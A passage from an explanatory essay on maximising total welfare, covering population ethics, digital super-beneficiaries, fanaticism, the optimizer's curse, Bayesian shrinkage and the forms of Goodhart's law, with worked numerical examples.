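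This answers Parfit's doubt, but it also changes the example. It seems monstrous to take bread from the hungry to make an ecstatic creature more ecstatic, but much less so to give up a great deal to end somebody's million years of agony. Some of the hostility to Nozick's monster may therefore come from the thought that it is already well off, which the plain sum ignores. Sen's example raises the same issue with two people whose lives are easy to imagine, so Parfit's doubt doesn't remove the underlying objection to the total.

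### Letting the number of people vary

Now let the planner choose how many people exist. There are R units of resources, which everyone shares equally. A person who consumes c units has a welfare of zero, which means that her life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Economists call c the subsistence level, although it may be well above what keeps a person alive. Let the welfare of someone who consumes x units be ln(x/c). Each doubling of consumption then adds about 0.69. With N people, everyone consumes R/N, and the total is

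N × ln(R / Nc).

Adding a person brings in her own welfare, but the others have to give up some consumption to make room for her. Each of the N others loses about 1/N of their share, which lowers their welfare by about 1/N, so together they lose about 1 unit of welfare. Adding people therefore raises the total as long as a newcomer's welfare would be above 1, and the total peaks when everyone's welfare is exactly 1. Each person then consumes about 2.72c (the number is e, the base of natural logarithms) whatever R is, so maximising the total would give a richer world more people but no higher standard of living.

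If R is 1,000c, the figures are as follows.

| People | Consumption each | Welfare each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100c | 4.61 | 46 |
| 100 | 10c | 2.30 | 230 |
| 368 | 2.72c | 1.00 | 368 |
| 600 | 1.67c | 0.51 | 306 |
| 990 | 1.01c | 0.01 | 10 |

The planner prefers 368 people with modest lives to ten rich people, because total welfare is 368 in the first case and 46 in the second. But she also prefers the ten rich people to 990 people near subsistence. Each person needs c units of resources before her life adds anything to the total, so a very crowded world uses nearly all its resources on subsistence. *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, a forum post, works through the same model with 100 times the subsistence level to share out, and finds that total welfare peaks at about 37 people.

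The result doesn't depend on the exact curve, provided that welfare is negative below some positive level of consumption and that extra consumption does less and less good. In *Optimum population size*, Greaves considers another family of curves that economists often use. For these curves, the best level of consumption is η^(1/(η−1)) times the subsistence level, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For plausible values of η, between 1.5 and 4, that is between about 1.6 and 2.25 times subsistence. Greaves says this is counterintuitive if our intuitions require everyone in the best population to consume many times the subsistence level, but she is not sure that they do.

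Other curves give very different answers. If welfare rises in a straight line above subsistence, the total is largest with one person, because each additional person uses up resources just to reach zero welfare. If welfare is the square root of consumption, people need no resources to reach zero welfare. The total is √(RN), which grows without limit as people are added, while each person's welfare shrinks towards zero.

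People also produce resources. One commenter on the forum post supposes that N people have N + √N units of resources in total, with a subsistence level of 1. Each person then consumes 1 + 1/√N, so adding people keeps raising total welfare even as every life gets closer to being barely worth living. Greaves considers such assumptions unrealistic, since on a finite planet output per head eventually falls as the population grows. The population that maximises total welfare is then finite, though larger than the one that maximises average welfare. Its size can still be very sensitive to the details. In one of her examples, changing a single combination of constants from 11 to 420 moves the best population from about five thousand to ten billion.

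### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit's best-known objection to the total is about ranking populations, whether or not anyone could bring them about. The repugnant conclusion is that for any ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. If each of the ten billion has a welfare of 100, their total is a trillion. A little over 100 trillion people at 0.01 each have a larger total. Parfit imagines that these people never suffer but have nothing in their lives except muzak and potatoes. He calls this population Z and describes it as another utility monster, one that we can imagine. Its extra welfare comes from the number of lives, so we only have to imagine one drab life and suppose there are a great many like it.

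The calculation with fixed resources may seem to answer him. In that model, a population with a welfare of 0.01 each would need more than 4,600 members and about 4.7 times the resources to beat the total of the ten rich people. With those resources, the planner could reach a still higher total by creating about 1,700 people with a welfare of 1. Under the model's assumptions, maximising the total never means choosing lives barely worth living.

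But Parfit had already noticed that people need resources just to reach subsistence, and he didn't think this rescued the principle. If Z is impossible, he argued, it is "merely technically impossible", and a utilitarian should regret that. He drew a comparison with the view that only the relief of suffering matters, which implies that it would be best to destroy all life on Earth painlessly. Someone who holds that view can't defend it by pointing out that we are unable to do this. Greaves, following the philosopher Michael Huemer, distinguishes the theoretical repugnant conclusion, which is about all conceivable populations, from the practical one, which is about populations we could actually bring about. The total implies the theoretical conclusion. The practical one is arguably harder to accept, but the total implies it only under special assumptions, so someone who uses the total only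 to make decisions has less to worry about than someone who thinks it correctly ranks every possible world.

Some philosophers accept the theoretical conclusion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) names Hudson, de Lazari-Radek and Singer, and Gustafsson among recent defenders of the total view. They can say that we are bad at imagining very large numbers, and that people may picture a life "barely worth living" as miserable, when by definition it contains more good than bad. This helps somewhat, but Parfit chose painless lives to avoid that confusion, and most people still think that Z is worse.

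Rejecting the total isn't enough to avoid the problem either, because Parfit's mere addition paradox uses weaker assumptions. In population A, ten billion people have a welfare of 100. In A+, the same people exist, along with another ten billion at 50 on a continent that nobody else has discovered. The extra people have lives well worth living and their existence is bad for nobody, so it is hard to believe that A+ is worse than A. In population B, all twenty billion have a welfare of 80. Compared with A+, B is more equal, is better for the worse off, and has a higher total and average, so it seems better. But if A+ isn't worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B can't be worse than A.

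Most people think that B is worse than A, so they have to give up one of these beliefs. Repeating the argument leads all the way to Z, unless some of the populations can't be compared. One way to stop it is to claim that the inequality in A+ makes A+ worse than A. Parfit warns that this claim has to be plausible on its own, and that blocking the conclusion is not enough reason to adopt it. Would it really have been better if the extra people had never lived?

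### Setting the bar above zero

A planner can count an added life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level higher than the point where life becomes worth living. Under critical-level utilitarianism, each person adds their welfare minus a fixed amount α, the critical level, to the score. With α at 1 in the model above, the best population falls from 368 people to about 135, each consuming 7.4c and having a welfare of 2. Adding enormous numbers of people with a welfare of 0.01 no longer helps, because each of them lowers the score by 0.99.

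Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, apply the earlier calculation to the number of generations instead of the number of people. In one of their cases, a family line has a stock of 150 units that never grows, and a life reaches the critical level at a consumption of 1 unit. The best plan is for 55 generations to consume about 2.7 units each and for the line then to end. If the family continued for ever, consumption would eventually fall below 1 and the score would go to minus infinity. Nakano and Nishimura call the ending an "altruistic termination" because it prevents lives below the critical level. Some of those lives would still have been worth living to the people who had them, which is a problem for critical levels.

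Suppose that the critical level α is 1 and that a thousand people live in agony, at −100 each. Their total score is −101,000. More than 202,000 people with modest but pleasant lives, at 0.5 each, would score even lower, because each counts as −0.5. The planner therefore has to prefer the thousand people in agony. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022), citing work by Asheim and Zuber, explains that the view implies the repugnant conclusion if the critical level is zero and this "very sadistic" conclusion if it is positive.

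A version of the repugnant conclusion also remains. A large enough population at 1.01 still beats any smaller population of people with wonderful lives, since each extra person adds 0.01 to the score. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) calls this kind of result the weak repugnant conclusion, and proves that no ranking can avoid both it and a weak version of the sadistic conclusion while meeting a few modest conditions about equality, increases in welfare and critical levels. Raising the critical level makes the weak repugnant conclusion easier to accept, since everyone in the huge population then has a better life, but it also counts more lives worth living as losses.

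Other rivals also have problems. Greaves points out that if the planner maximises average welfare and resources are fixed, the best population is a single person. Rank-discounted utilitarianism gives less and less weight to additional lives. Nakano and Nishimura object that it can rank a small population with very good lives above a larger one that is also well off.

Results like these help the utilitarian up to a point. If every way of ranking populations has an ugly implication, the repugnant conclusion isn't enough reason to reject the total. But the implications aren't all equally ugly, and someone who finds the repugnant conclusion much worse than the others can still reasonably accept one of those instead.

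### Changing the kind of being

So far everyone has been human, which limits how much welfare a given amount of resources can produce. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom remove that limit in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) by considering minds that run on computers and whose interests matter morally. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary". They prefer this term to "utility monster", which they think could offend such beings.

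They describe nine routes to such beings, and several don't require any single mind to be extraordinary. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could soon outnumber people. They could also need little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. The point about finished projects in *Negative Utility Monsters* counts against treating all those years as equally valuable within a single life, but it doesn't apply to large numbers of separate minds.

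Digital minds might also feel more pleasure. Human enjoyment fades with boredom and habit, which engineers could leave out. Shulman and Bostrom add that natural selection may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because an animal in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. A designed mind wouldn't need this asymmetry. If welfare consists of things like friendship, knowledge and achievement, digital minds might have more of those as well.

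Their argument about size is the closest to the mathematics of maximising. The largest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it needs as it gets bigger, and from a few gigantic minds if welfare grows faster. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship happened to change at about our size, which would be a surprising coincidence.

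If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the easiest way to raise the total is to create beings who are easy to please. Engineers could build a mind whose only wish is that there should be at least fourteen stars, or that someone should press a particular red button at least once. It would then have everything it wants for ever. Under the 0-to-1 rescaling from the previous section, each such mind would score a full 1, which hardly any human does. A planner could raise the total more by building more of these minds than by curing anybody's illness. The planner would not have to change any existing person's wishes, which would raise further problems.

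Someone who finds this absurd can reject the theory of welfare and still accept adding welfare up. A hedonist will say that satisfying a wish about stars does no good to a mind that feels nothing. Some preference theorists exclude unreasonable wishes, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could meet most requirements of this kind by building minds that want love, knowledge and company, approve of those wants, and can satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. Stricter theories may increase the resources needed to satisfy such a mind, but not obviously to the amount a human being needs.

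If super-beneficiaries already exist, simple utilitarianism implies that we should give them everything and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful to them. Maximising average welfare doesn't avoid this, because replacing people with happier beings raises the average too. Non-utilitarians also face the problem. If a state pays everyone a basic income and digital minds have an equal claim to it, a rapidly copied population could push the payment below what a human needs to survive.

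Shulman and Bostrom also consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humanity the remaining 0.01%. Total welfare would be about 99.99% as high as if the super-beneficiaries got everything. Humans might find the split at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because the digital economy would be so enormous. Most people would consider this an excellent compromise, but a planner who must choose the largest total would still give the last 0.01% to the super-beneficiaries, however small the gain and whatever happens to humanity.

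How soon any of this might matter is very uncertain. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. They asked respondents to assume that somebody creates the first digital mind by 2040, and to estimate how much of all digital welfare would, ten years after its creation, belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%. The sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds so quickly or make money from them, and some doubted that "1,000 times the welfare of a human" means anything. Others saw no upper limit on welfare once biology no longer constrains it.

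Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who already take digital minds seriously, which makes the scepticism more striking. But the question was only about individual minds with enormous capacities, so respondents were doubting the near-term importance of Nozick's kind of monster. They were much more willing to expect something like Parfit's, in which the welfare is spread across a large number of ordinary minds. The same survey's median estimates suggest that digital minds could collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first.

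### Small probabilities of enormous totals

A planner who maximises the expected total cannot dismiss an outcome just because it is unlikely. To calculate the expected total, the planner multiplies the total in each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If the total has no upper limit, a large enough outcome can make up for any probability above zero, however low.

The standard example is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use secret powers to create 10³⁰ happy lives, each with a welfare of 1. The planner puts the chance of this at one in 10²⁰. The expected gain is still 10¹⁰ units of welfare, far more than five dollars could achieve in any ordinary way, so she has to pay. If she thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more lives. She can refuse every such offer only if her confidence falls at least as fast as the promises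 grow, and it isn't clear that it always should. The same reasoning could lead a government to give up a certain cure for millions of people for a tiny chance of an astronomically large future. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it always accepts gambles of this kind when the prize is big enough.

The planner could put a ceiling on how much a total can be worth. But then, as the total approaches the ceiling, saving a thousand people counts for less and less merely because so many others already exist, and she is no longer just adding up welfare. She could instead ignore any probability below some threshold, but she would have to be careful about which probabilities she applies it to. A factory that exposes each of ten billion people to a one-in-a-billion risk of death will kill ten of them on average. If she applies the threshold to each person's risk, she will approve the factory as though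 it were harmless.

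## How picking the highest estimate selects for error

A planner who wants to maximise total welfare has to work from estimates. She might survey a thousand people about three housing schemes, and some of her estimated totals will be too high and others too low. Even if the errors don't favour any scheme in advance, the scheme with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

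### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Let v be an option's true total and V = v + error be the planner's estimate of it. The errors average zero, so if she repeated the survey many times, her estimates for each option would average to its true total. But she runs it once and chooses the option with the highest V, and an option is more likely to have the highest V if its error is large and positive.

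Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, so the planner should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 3.24 with a thousand, because each added option is another chance of a large overestimate.

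The general proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Let V\* and v\* be the estimate and true total of the chosen option, and V′ and v′ those of the option that is truly best. Then

V\* − v\* ≥ V\* − v′ ≥ V′ − v′.

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true total than v′, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than V\*. So the chosen option's overestimate is at least as large as the truly best option's. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because the errors don't affect which option is truly best, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

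The curse is weaker when the options' true totals are further apart. If the true totals are −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time and her expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gave these expected disappointments to replace the 2006 paper's figures of 0.22 and 0.05, which came from a mistake in the simulation.

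A statistics blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that a planner may choose as well as she can with the information she has and be wrong only about how much she will get. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use a simple identity to separate overestimating the chosen option from choosing the wrong one. In the three-person example from the first section, where A's 20 was really 18, option Z had a measured total of 17 and a true total of 15, while Y was truly worth 16. A planner who chooses Z gets 2 units less than she expected. One of those units is regret, since she would have got it by choosing Y. The other is the gap between her estimate of 17 and the best available total of 16, which she could not have avoided by choosing differently.

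Berman and colleagues then compared ways of correcting the estimates in simulated experiments. To minimise regret, they recommend choosing the treatment with the highest uncorrected average. The best way to predict how well the winner will do depends on how much the treatments differ. If they are nearly equal, it works well to choose the winner with one part of the data, estimate its value with another, and then swap the parts. If they are very different, the uncorrected average predicts best. Correction also makes an estimate noisier, so a planner who requires strong evidence before replacing an existing policy may reject a real improvement.

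### Errors that cancel out and errors that add up

A total over many people contains many separate errors, some of which cancel out. Suppose each person's figure has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors are independent, so that one person's error gives no information about anyone else's. The error in the total over n people then has a standard deviation of σ√n. If one scheme is better than another by an average of δ per person, the real difference between their totals is nδ, which grows faster than the error as n increases. Adding people therefore makes it easier to find the better scheme.

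(This assumes that the average difference stays at δ as the planner adds people. If each new person is equally likely to gain or lose from the scheme, the real difference also tends to grow only as √n, and adding people doesn't help.)

Now suppose the survey describes one scheme with an attractive drawing, so that everyone overrates it by roughly the same amount. If this shared error has standard deviation s per person, it contributes ns to the error in the total, and the overall standard deviation is

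√(nσ² + n²s²).

Here are the figures when σ is 10 and s is only 0.5.

| People | From independent errors | From the shared error | Overall | Overall, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 112 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,099 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 500,100 | 0.50 |

The shared error is only a twentieth of the size of each person's own error, but it grows from the smaller problem in a survey of a hundred people to nearly the whole problem in a survey of a million. Suppose one scheme is better by 0.2 per person. Without the shared error, a planner who surveyed a million people would measure a total difference of about 200,000, with errors of around 10,000, and would almost certainly choose the better scheme. With the shared error, she could easily choose the wrong one. If three schemes were equally good and each had its own shared error of this size,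 the estimate for the winner would still be about 0.42 per person too high on average, however many people she surveyed.

An error that affects every option equally doesn't change the ranking. For example, sunny weather might make people answer more cheerfully and raise every scheme's figures by the same amount. Smith and Winkler compare independent and shared errors using two equally good options, each of which the planner is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time, and she will then choose an option she has overestimated. If the two errors are always the same, her estimate for the chosen option is too high only half the time and is right on average. How much trouble an error causes therefore depends on whether it is common to all the people and whether it is specific to one option.

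### Pulling estimates towards the average

Errors can also be larger for some options than for others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 20 in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. Anyone who chooses the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. In the same way, choosing the highest estimated total favours policies whose effects are hard to measure.

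Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner believed beforehand. Suppose she thinks that the true totals of schemes like these follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. This belief is her prior. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the error in an option's estimated total. By Bayes' rule, her best guess at the true total after seeing the estimate V is

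μ + B(V − μ), where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it reduces the distance between the estimate and the prior mean. When the estimate is very accurate, B is close to 1 and shrinkage hardly changes the estimate, but as the estimate gets noisier, B falls towards 0 and the planner relies mostly on her prior.

For example, let μ be 50 and τ be 10. Scheme P has an estimate of 80 with an error of 10, so B is 0.5 and the shrunken estimate is 65. Scheme Q has an estimate of 72 with an error of 5, so B is 0.8 and the shrunken estimate is 67.6. P leads by 8 before shrinking, but Q leads by 2.6 afterwards. If the two errors had been the same size, both estimates would have moved towards μ by the same proportion, and the planner would have expected less from P but still ranked it first.

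If the prior is right, the shrunken estimates don't suffer from the same problem as the originals, although another commenter objected that they must, since they are still estimates. The original estimates are correct on average for a given true total, whereas the shrunken ones are correct on average for a given set of original estimates. Across all the occasions when the planner saw an 80 with an error of 10, for example, the true totals would average 65. Choosing the highest shrunken estimate doesn't disturb this average, because the calculation has already taken into account the estimates that determine her choice. She needs estimates that are correct in this second sense because she knows the original estimates but not the true totals.

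Shrinkage also partly answers Pascal's mugger from the previous section. Let μ be 0 and τ be 10, and suppose the error in a claim is as large as the claim. A claim of 10 then shrinks to 5, a claim of 100 to about 1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.1, so the mugger does worse by promising more. The forum post similarly concludes that astronomically high estimates of a charity's value warrant some scepticism. But the result depends on a prior that makes huge totals practically impossible. A planner who assigns a one-in-10²⁰ chance to 10³⁰ happy lives doesn't have that prior, and the formula can't show that she should.

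### When the prior is wrong

If the prior is wrong, shrinkage can leave the curse in place or even make the choice worse. If the planner in the previous example believes that μ is 70 when it is really 50, P shrinks to 75 and Q to 71.6, so she goes back to choosing P. Noisy estimates move furthest towards the prior mean, so an overly optimistic prior favours the options she knows least about.

She can also be wrong about τ, which measures how much the true totals vary. Suppose τ is 10, and she is comparing three options whose estimates each have an error of 10. Without shrinkage, the winner's estimate is about 6 too high on average. If she thinks τ is 20, she shrinks too little, and the winner's estimate is still about 3.6 too high. If she thinks τ is 5, she shrinks too much, and it is about 3.6 too low. Estimates that are too low can also do harm, because she could reject a worthwhile policy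 whose estimate doesn't cover its cost.

Planners can rely less on guesswork by estimating the prior from the options themselves. Lindley and Smith (1972), in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, combine each estimate with the average of all the estimates, so the extreme ones move furthest. This works best when there are many similar options, since the average result for bus routes is little help in estimating the effect of a vaccine. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian methods may be especially sensitive to the prior when applied to results selected for being high. It proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, which reduces that sensitivity.

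The statistical models that planners use to fill in missing information also shrink their estimates, to avoid fitting noise, and this can create errors that better data handling doesn't remove. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) considers planners who predict how each person would fare under each possible decision, choose the decisions with the best predictions, and then use predictions to estimate the benefit. A common safeguard is to split the data in half, choosing decisions with one half and calculating their benefit with a new model fitted to the other. This deals with random errors, because a chance overestimate in one half is unlikely to recur in the other. But if a decision is harmful and rare in the data, a model that shrinks uncertain effects towards zero will underestimate the harm, and so will a model fitted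 to the other half.

Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities and designed the simulation so that no policy could beat assigning people at random. The usual method, which relies on predictions, still reported employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published studies of refugee assignment. The method could therefore have produced similar figures with no real benefit. This doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the research groups has since established gains using a method that doesn't rely on such predictions. The problem may be widespread, since 53 of the 55 *Management Science* papers that Bastani and colleagues sampled used predictions in the same way as the original method.

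A safer method requires data in which people were assigned at random with known probabilities. The planner looks only at people whose assignment matches the one she now recommends, and weights each of them to account for how likely that match was. But there may be very few such people, which makes her estimate of the benefit noisy.

### Four ways to lose the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant call the optimizer's curse and its relatives regressional Goodhart. The measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high measure selects partly for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest type to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule, but the planner's difficulties with her prior suggest that it still isn't easy. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart, which can't be solved by reducing the noise alone.

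Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a measure and a goal changes outside the familiar range. Suppose a person who works h hours a week earns 10h and has a welfare of 10h − h²/10, because work is tiring. In a population where everyone works between 20 and 40 hours, people who earn more are always better off, with welfare rising from 160 to 240. A planner who concludes that earnings are a good measure of welfare, and maximises them by having everyone work 90 hours, reduces each person's welfare to 90. She could make this mistake even with perfect measurements of the existing population, because earnings leave out tiredness, which never outweighed the benefit of extra earnings between 20 and 40 hours.

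A measure can also predict welfare without causing it. Suppose healthy people are happier and are also more likely to sing in choirs. Choir membership then predicts welfare quite well, but a planner who gets everyone to join a choir doesn't make anybody healthier. This is causal Goodhart, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises as the case where intervening on the measure may fail to affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with written answers. If informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that may be no better. An experiment would help the planner more than a bigger survey, because randomly inviting some people to join a choir would show whether singing made them happier.

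In adversarial Goodhart, somebody manipulates the measure. A does this by reporting 20 instead of 18 to get option Z, and a hospital does it by turning away the sickest patients to improve its recovery rate. The measure's past accuracy may be weak evidence that it is still accurate, because people had less reason to manipulate it before it affected decisions. Shrinkage doesn't solve this either. If A knows the planner will halve the distance between each report and the average, A can exaggerate twice as much.

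One policy can involve several of these types of error. A town that pays schools for high exam results may reward some schools for a lucky year, some for intensive drilling that doesn't help the children, and some for cheating. So a planner who finds that one type explains part of a disappointing result can't assume that it explains the rest.

### How the size of rare errors matters

Regressional Goodhart makes a winner worse than its estimate, but it may still be better to pick the winner than an option with a lower estimate. Can it ever be harmful to select more strictly? El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a simple model,

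M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For most of the paper they assume that ξ is independent of G, so that good options are no more overrated than bad ones. Someone ranks a large set of options by M and keeps only the top fraction α. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law when further selection becomes useless for the goal, and a strong one when it becomes harmful. Which of these occurs depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly large errors become rarer as their size increases.

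A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose half the options are truly worth 1 and the other half 0, and a planner keeps every option whose measured value is above some bar. To survive, a good option needs an error larger than the bar minus 1, while a bad one needs an error larger than the bar. The table gives the percentage of surviving options that are good, for three kinds of error. The normal errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The exponential errors exceed x with probability e⁻ˣ. The power-law errors are at least 1 and exceed any x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

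| Bar | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 73% | 57% |

With normal errors, very large errors are so rare that a little extra welfare greatly raises an option's chance of clearing a high bar. An error above 4 is about 110 times as likely as one above 5, so nearly all the options that clear a bar of 5 are good. With exponential errors, raising the bar by one unit removes the same proportion of good and bad options, so a stricter bar doesn't increase the share that are good. With power-law errors, an error above 10 is only a third more likely than one above 11. Options that clear a bar of 11 do so because of an enormous error, and good options have only a slight advantage. At a very high bar, the options that clear it are hardly better than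 a random selection.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer this slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, average welfare first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls, and finally returns to its level without selection. If both the goal and the errors follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal has the heavier tail, an enormous measured value is usually due to an enormous true value, and the measure works better as selection gets stricter.

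If welfare and the errors in measuring it are both normally distributed, the correlation between measured and actual welfare among the top-scoring options falls slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter. A correlation of 0.9 across all options drops to about 0.54 among the top 1% and about 0.36 among the top one in a million. It falls because the top options all have similar measured values, so the remaining differences in welfare are largely unrelated to the measure. But the average welfare of the selected options keeps rising. Among the top 1%, it is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.7 if options were selected on welfare directly. So a falling correlation among the selected options doesn't by itself mean that the selection is doing harm.

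### A rule of thumb for when to stop

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors have heavy tails, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of the options than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all options. The formula gives startling results. With a correlation of 0.9, which most social scientists would be delighted with, a planner should stop at the top 49% (48.4% before their rounding). With a correlation of 0.99 she should stop at about the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, she would need a correlation of 0.99995.

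These figures are best read as a warning that a high correlation guarantees little. The supporting theorem assumes that welfare is bounded and evenly spread, that errors are independent of welfare and follow a power law, and that the errors are small overall. Even under these assumptions, it gives the point at which selection becomes harmful only up to a factor that depends on the tail of the error distribution. At a correlation of 0.9, the errors are nearly half as large as the variation in welfare, so the assumption of small errors is doubtful.

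Other assumptions give very different limits. For normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that measure and goal remain clearly correlated among the top options as long as α is above roughly exp(−ρ²/(2(1 − ρ²))). That threshold is about 12% for a correlation of 0.9 and one in fifty billion for 0.99. In one of their examples with power laws for both goal and errors, the rule of thumb would limit selection to one option in 256, but the correlation becomes negative only at about one in four million. A planner who followed the rule in either case would needlessly give up a great deal of welfare. She needs to know about the tail, which the overall correlation doesn't describe.

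Heavy tails can also defeat a penalty for departing from ordinary practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, proves this for AI training where the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different actions have changed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) summarise the result in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*: if measured rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a way of acting that has an arbitrarily high measured reward, a small penalty and a low true reward.

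Suppose, for example, that under ordinary practice an error above x occurs with probability 1/x³. A planner changes her behaviour so that errors above a billion, which used to happen once in 10²⁷ decisions, now happen once in a million. Her average measured result rises by about 1,000, while the penalty is only about 0.00005. Her actual results hardly change, because she acts as before in 999,999 of every million cases. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, errors above a billion would be so improbable under ordinary practice that the same change would carry a penalty of about 500 billion.

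### When the worst options are the most overrated

If errors are independent of welfare, selecting by the measure can't do worse on average than choosing at random. A better option needs a smaller error to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Further selection can then do harm only in comparison with stopping earlier.

This protection disappears if bad options have larger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level of welfare, but have heavier tails for worse options. The largest errors then tend to belong to the worst options, and as selection gets stricter, the average welfare of the selected options falls without limit. Comparing the average error and standard deviation for good and bad options wouldn't reveal the problem. The same could happen with real policies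 if sensible ones have roughly predictable effects, while reckless ones include a few whose benefits are greatly overestimated because nobody has tried anything like them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. They also add a category to the weak and strong versions of the law. In the benign version, measure and goal become uncorrelated among the top options, but welfare still rises to its maximum. This is what happens when goal and discrepancy are both normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. With a and b as the variances of the goal and the discrepancy, and c as the covariance between them, the average goal among options that measure above a high bar m is approximately

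m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If c is zero, the multiplier is a/(a + b), which is the shrinkage factor B from earlier. The requirement that the goal varies more than the discrepancy guarantees that a + c is positive, so a higher measured value still indicates a better option. Without it, raising the bar can lower average welfare even when errors are normally distributed. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, errors are large and tend to be higher for worse options. The multiplier is then −0.25, so every increase of 4 in the bar lowers average welfare by 1.

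In the other case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger when welfare is low. Welfare among the selected options falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter, because in this example a lighter tail makes a very large error stronger evidence that the option is bad. So a planner needs to know which options have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is, to predict how quickly selection becomes harmful.

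Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI systems can't locate the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, and that the strong version of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under intense optimisation. The first claim is convincing in many cases, because extreme errors are rare and even a large sample of ordinary options may contain none. The second is harder to accept in general, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results include cases where strict selection works well, and their theorems don't establish how common each case is. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how often heavy tails occur.

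The errors in welfare figures depend heavily on how the figures are produced. If each person answers on a scale from 0 to 10, no individual error can exceed 10, and the sum of many people's independent errors is close to normally distributed. The 0-to-1 rescaling described earlier limits individual errors in the same way. But a planner who estimates a policy's benefits by multiplying several uncertain numbers, such as the people reached, the years of benefit and the welfare gained per year, can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Errors that multiply tend to follow a log-normal distribution, which has a heavier tail than a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have only numerical results for that case, and they warn that these may be unreliable.

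## What happens to the parts of welfare left out of the measure

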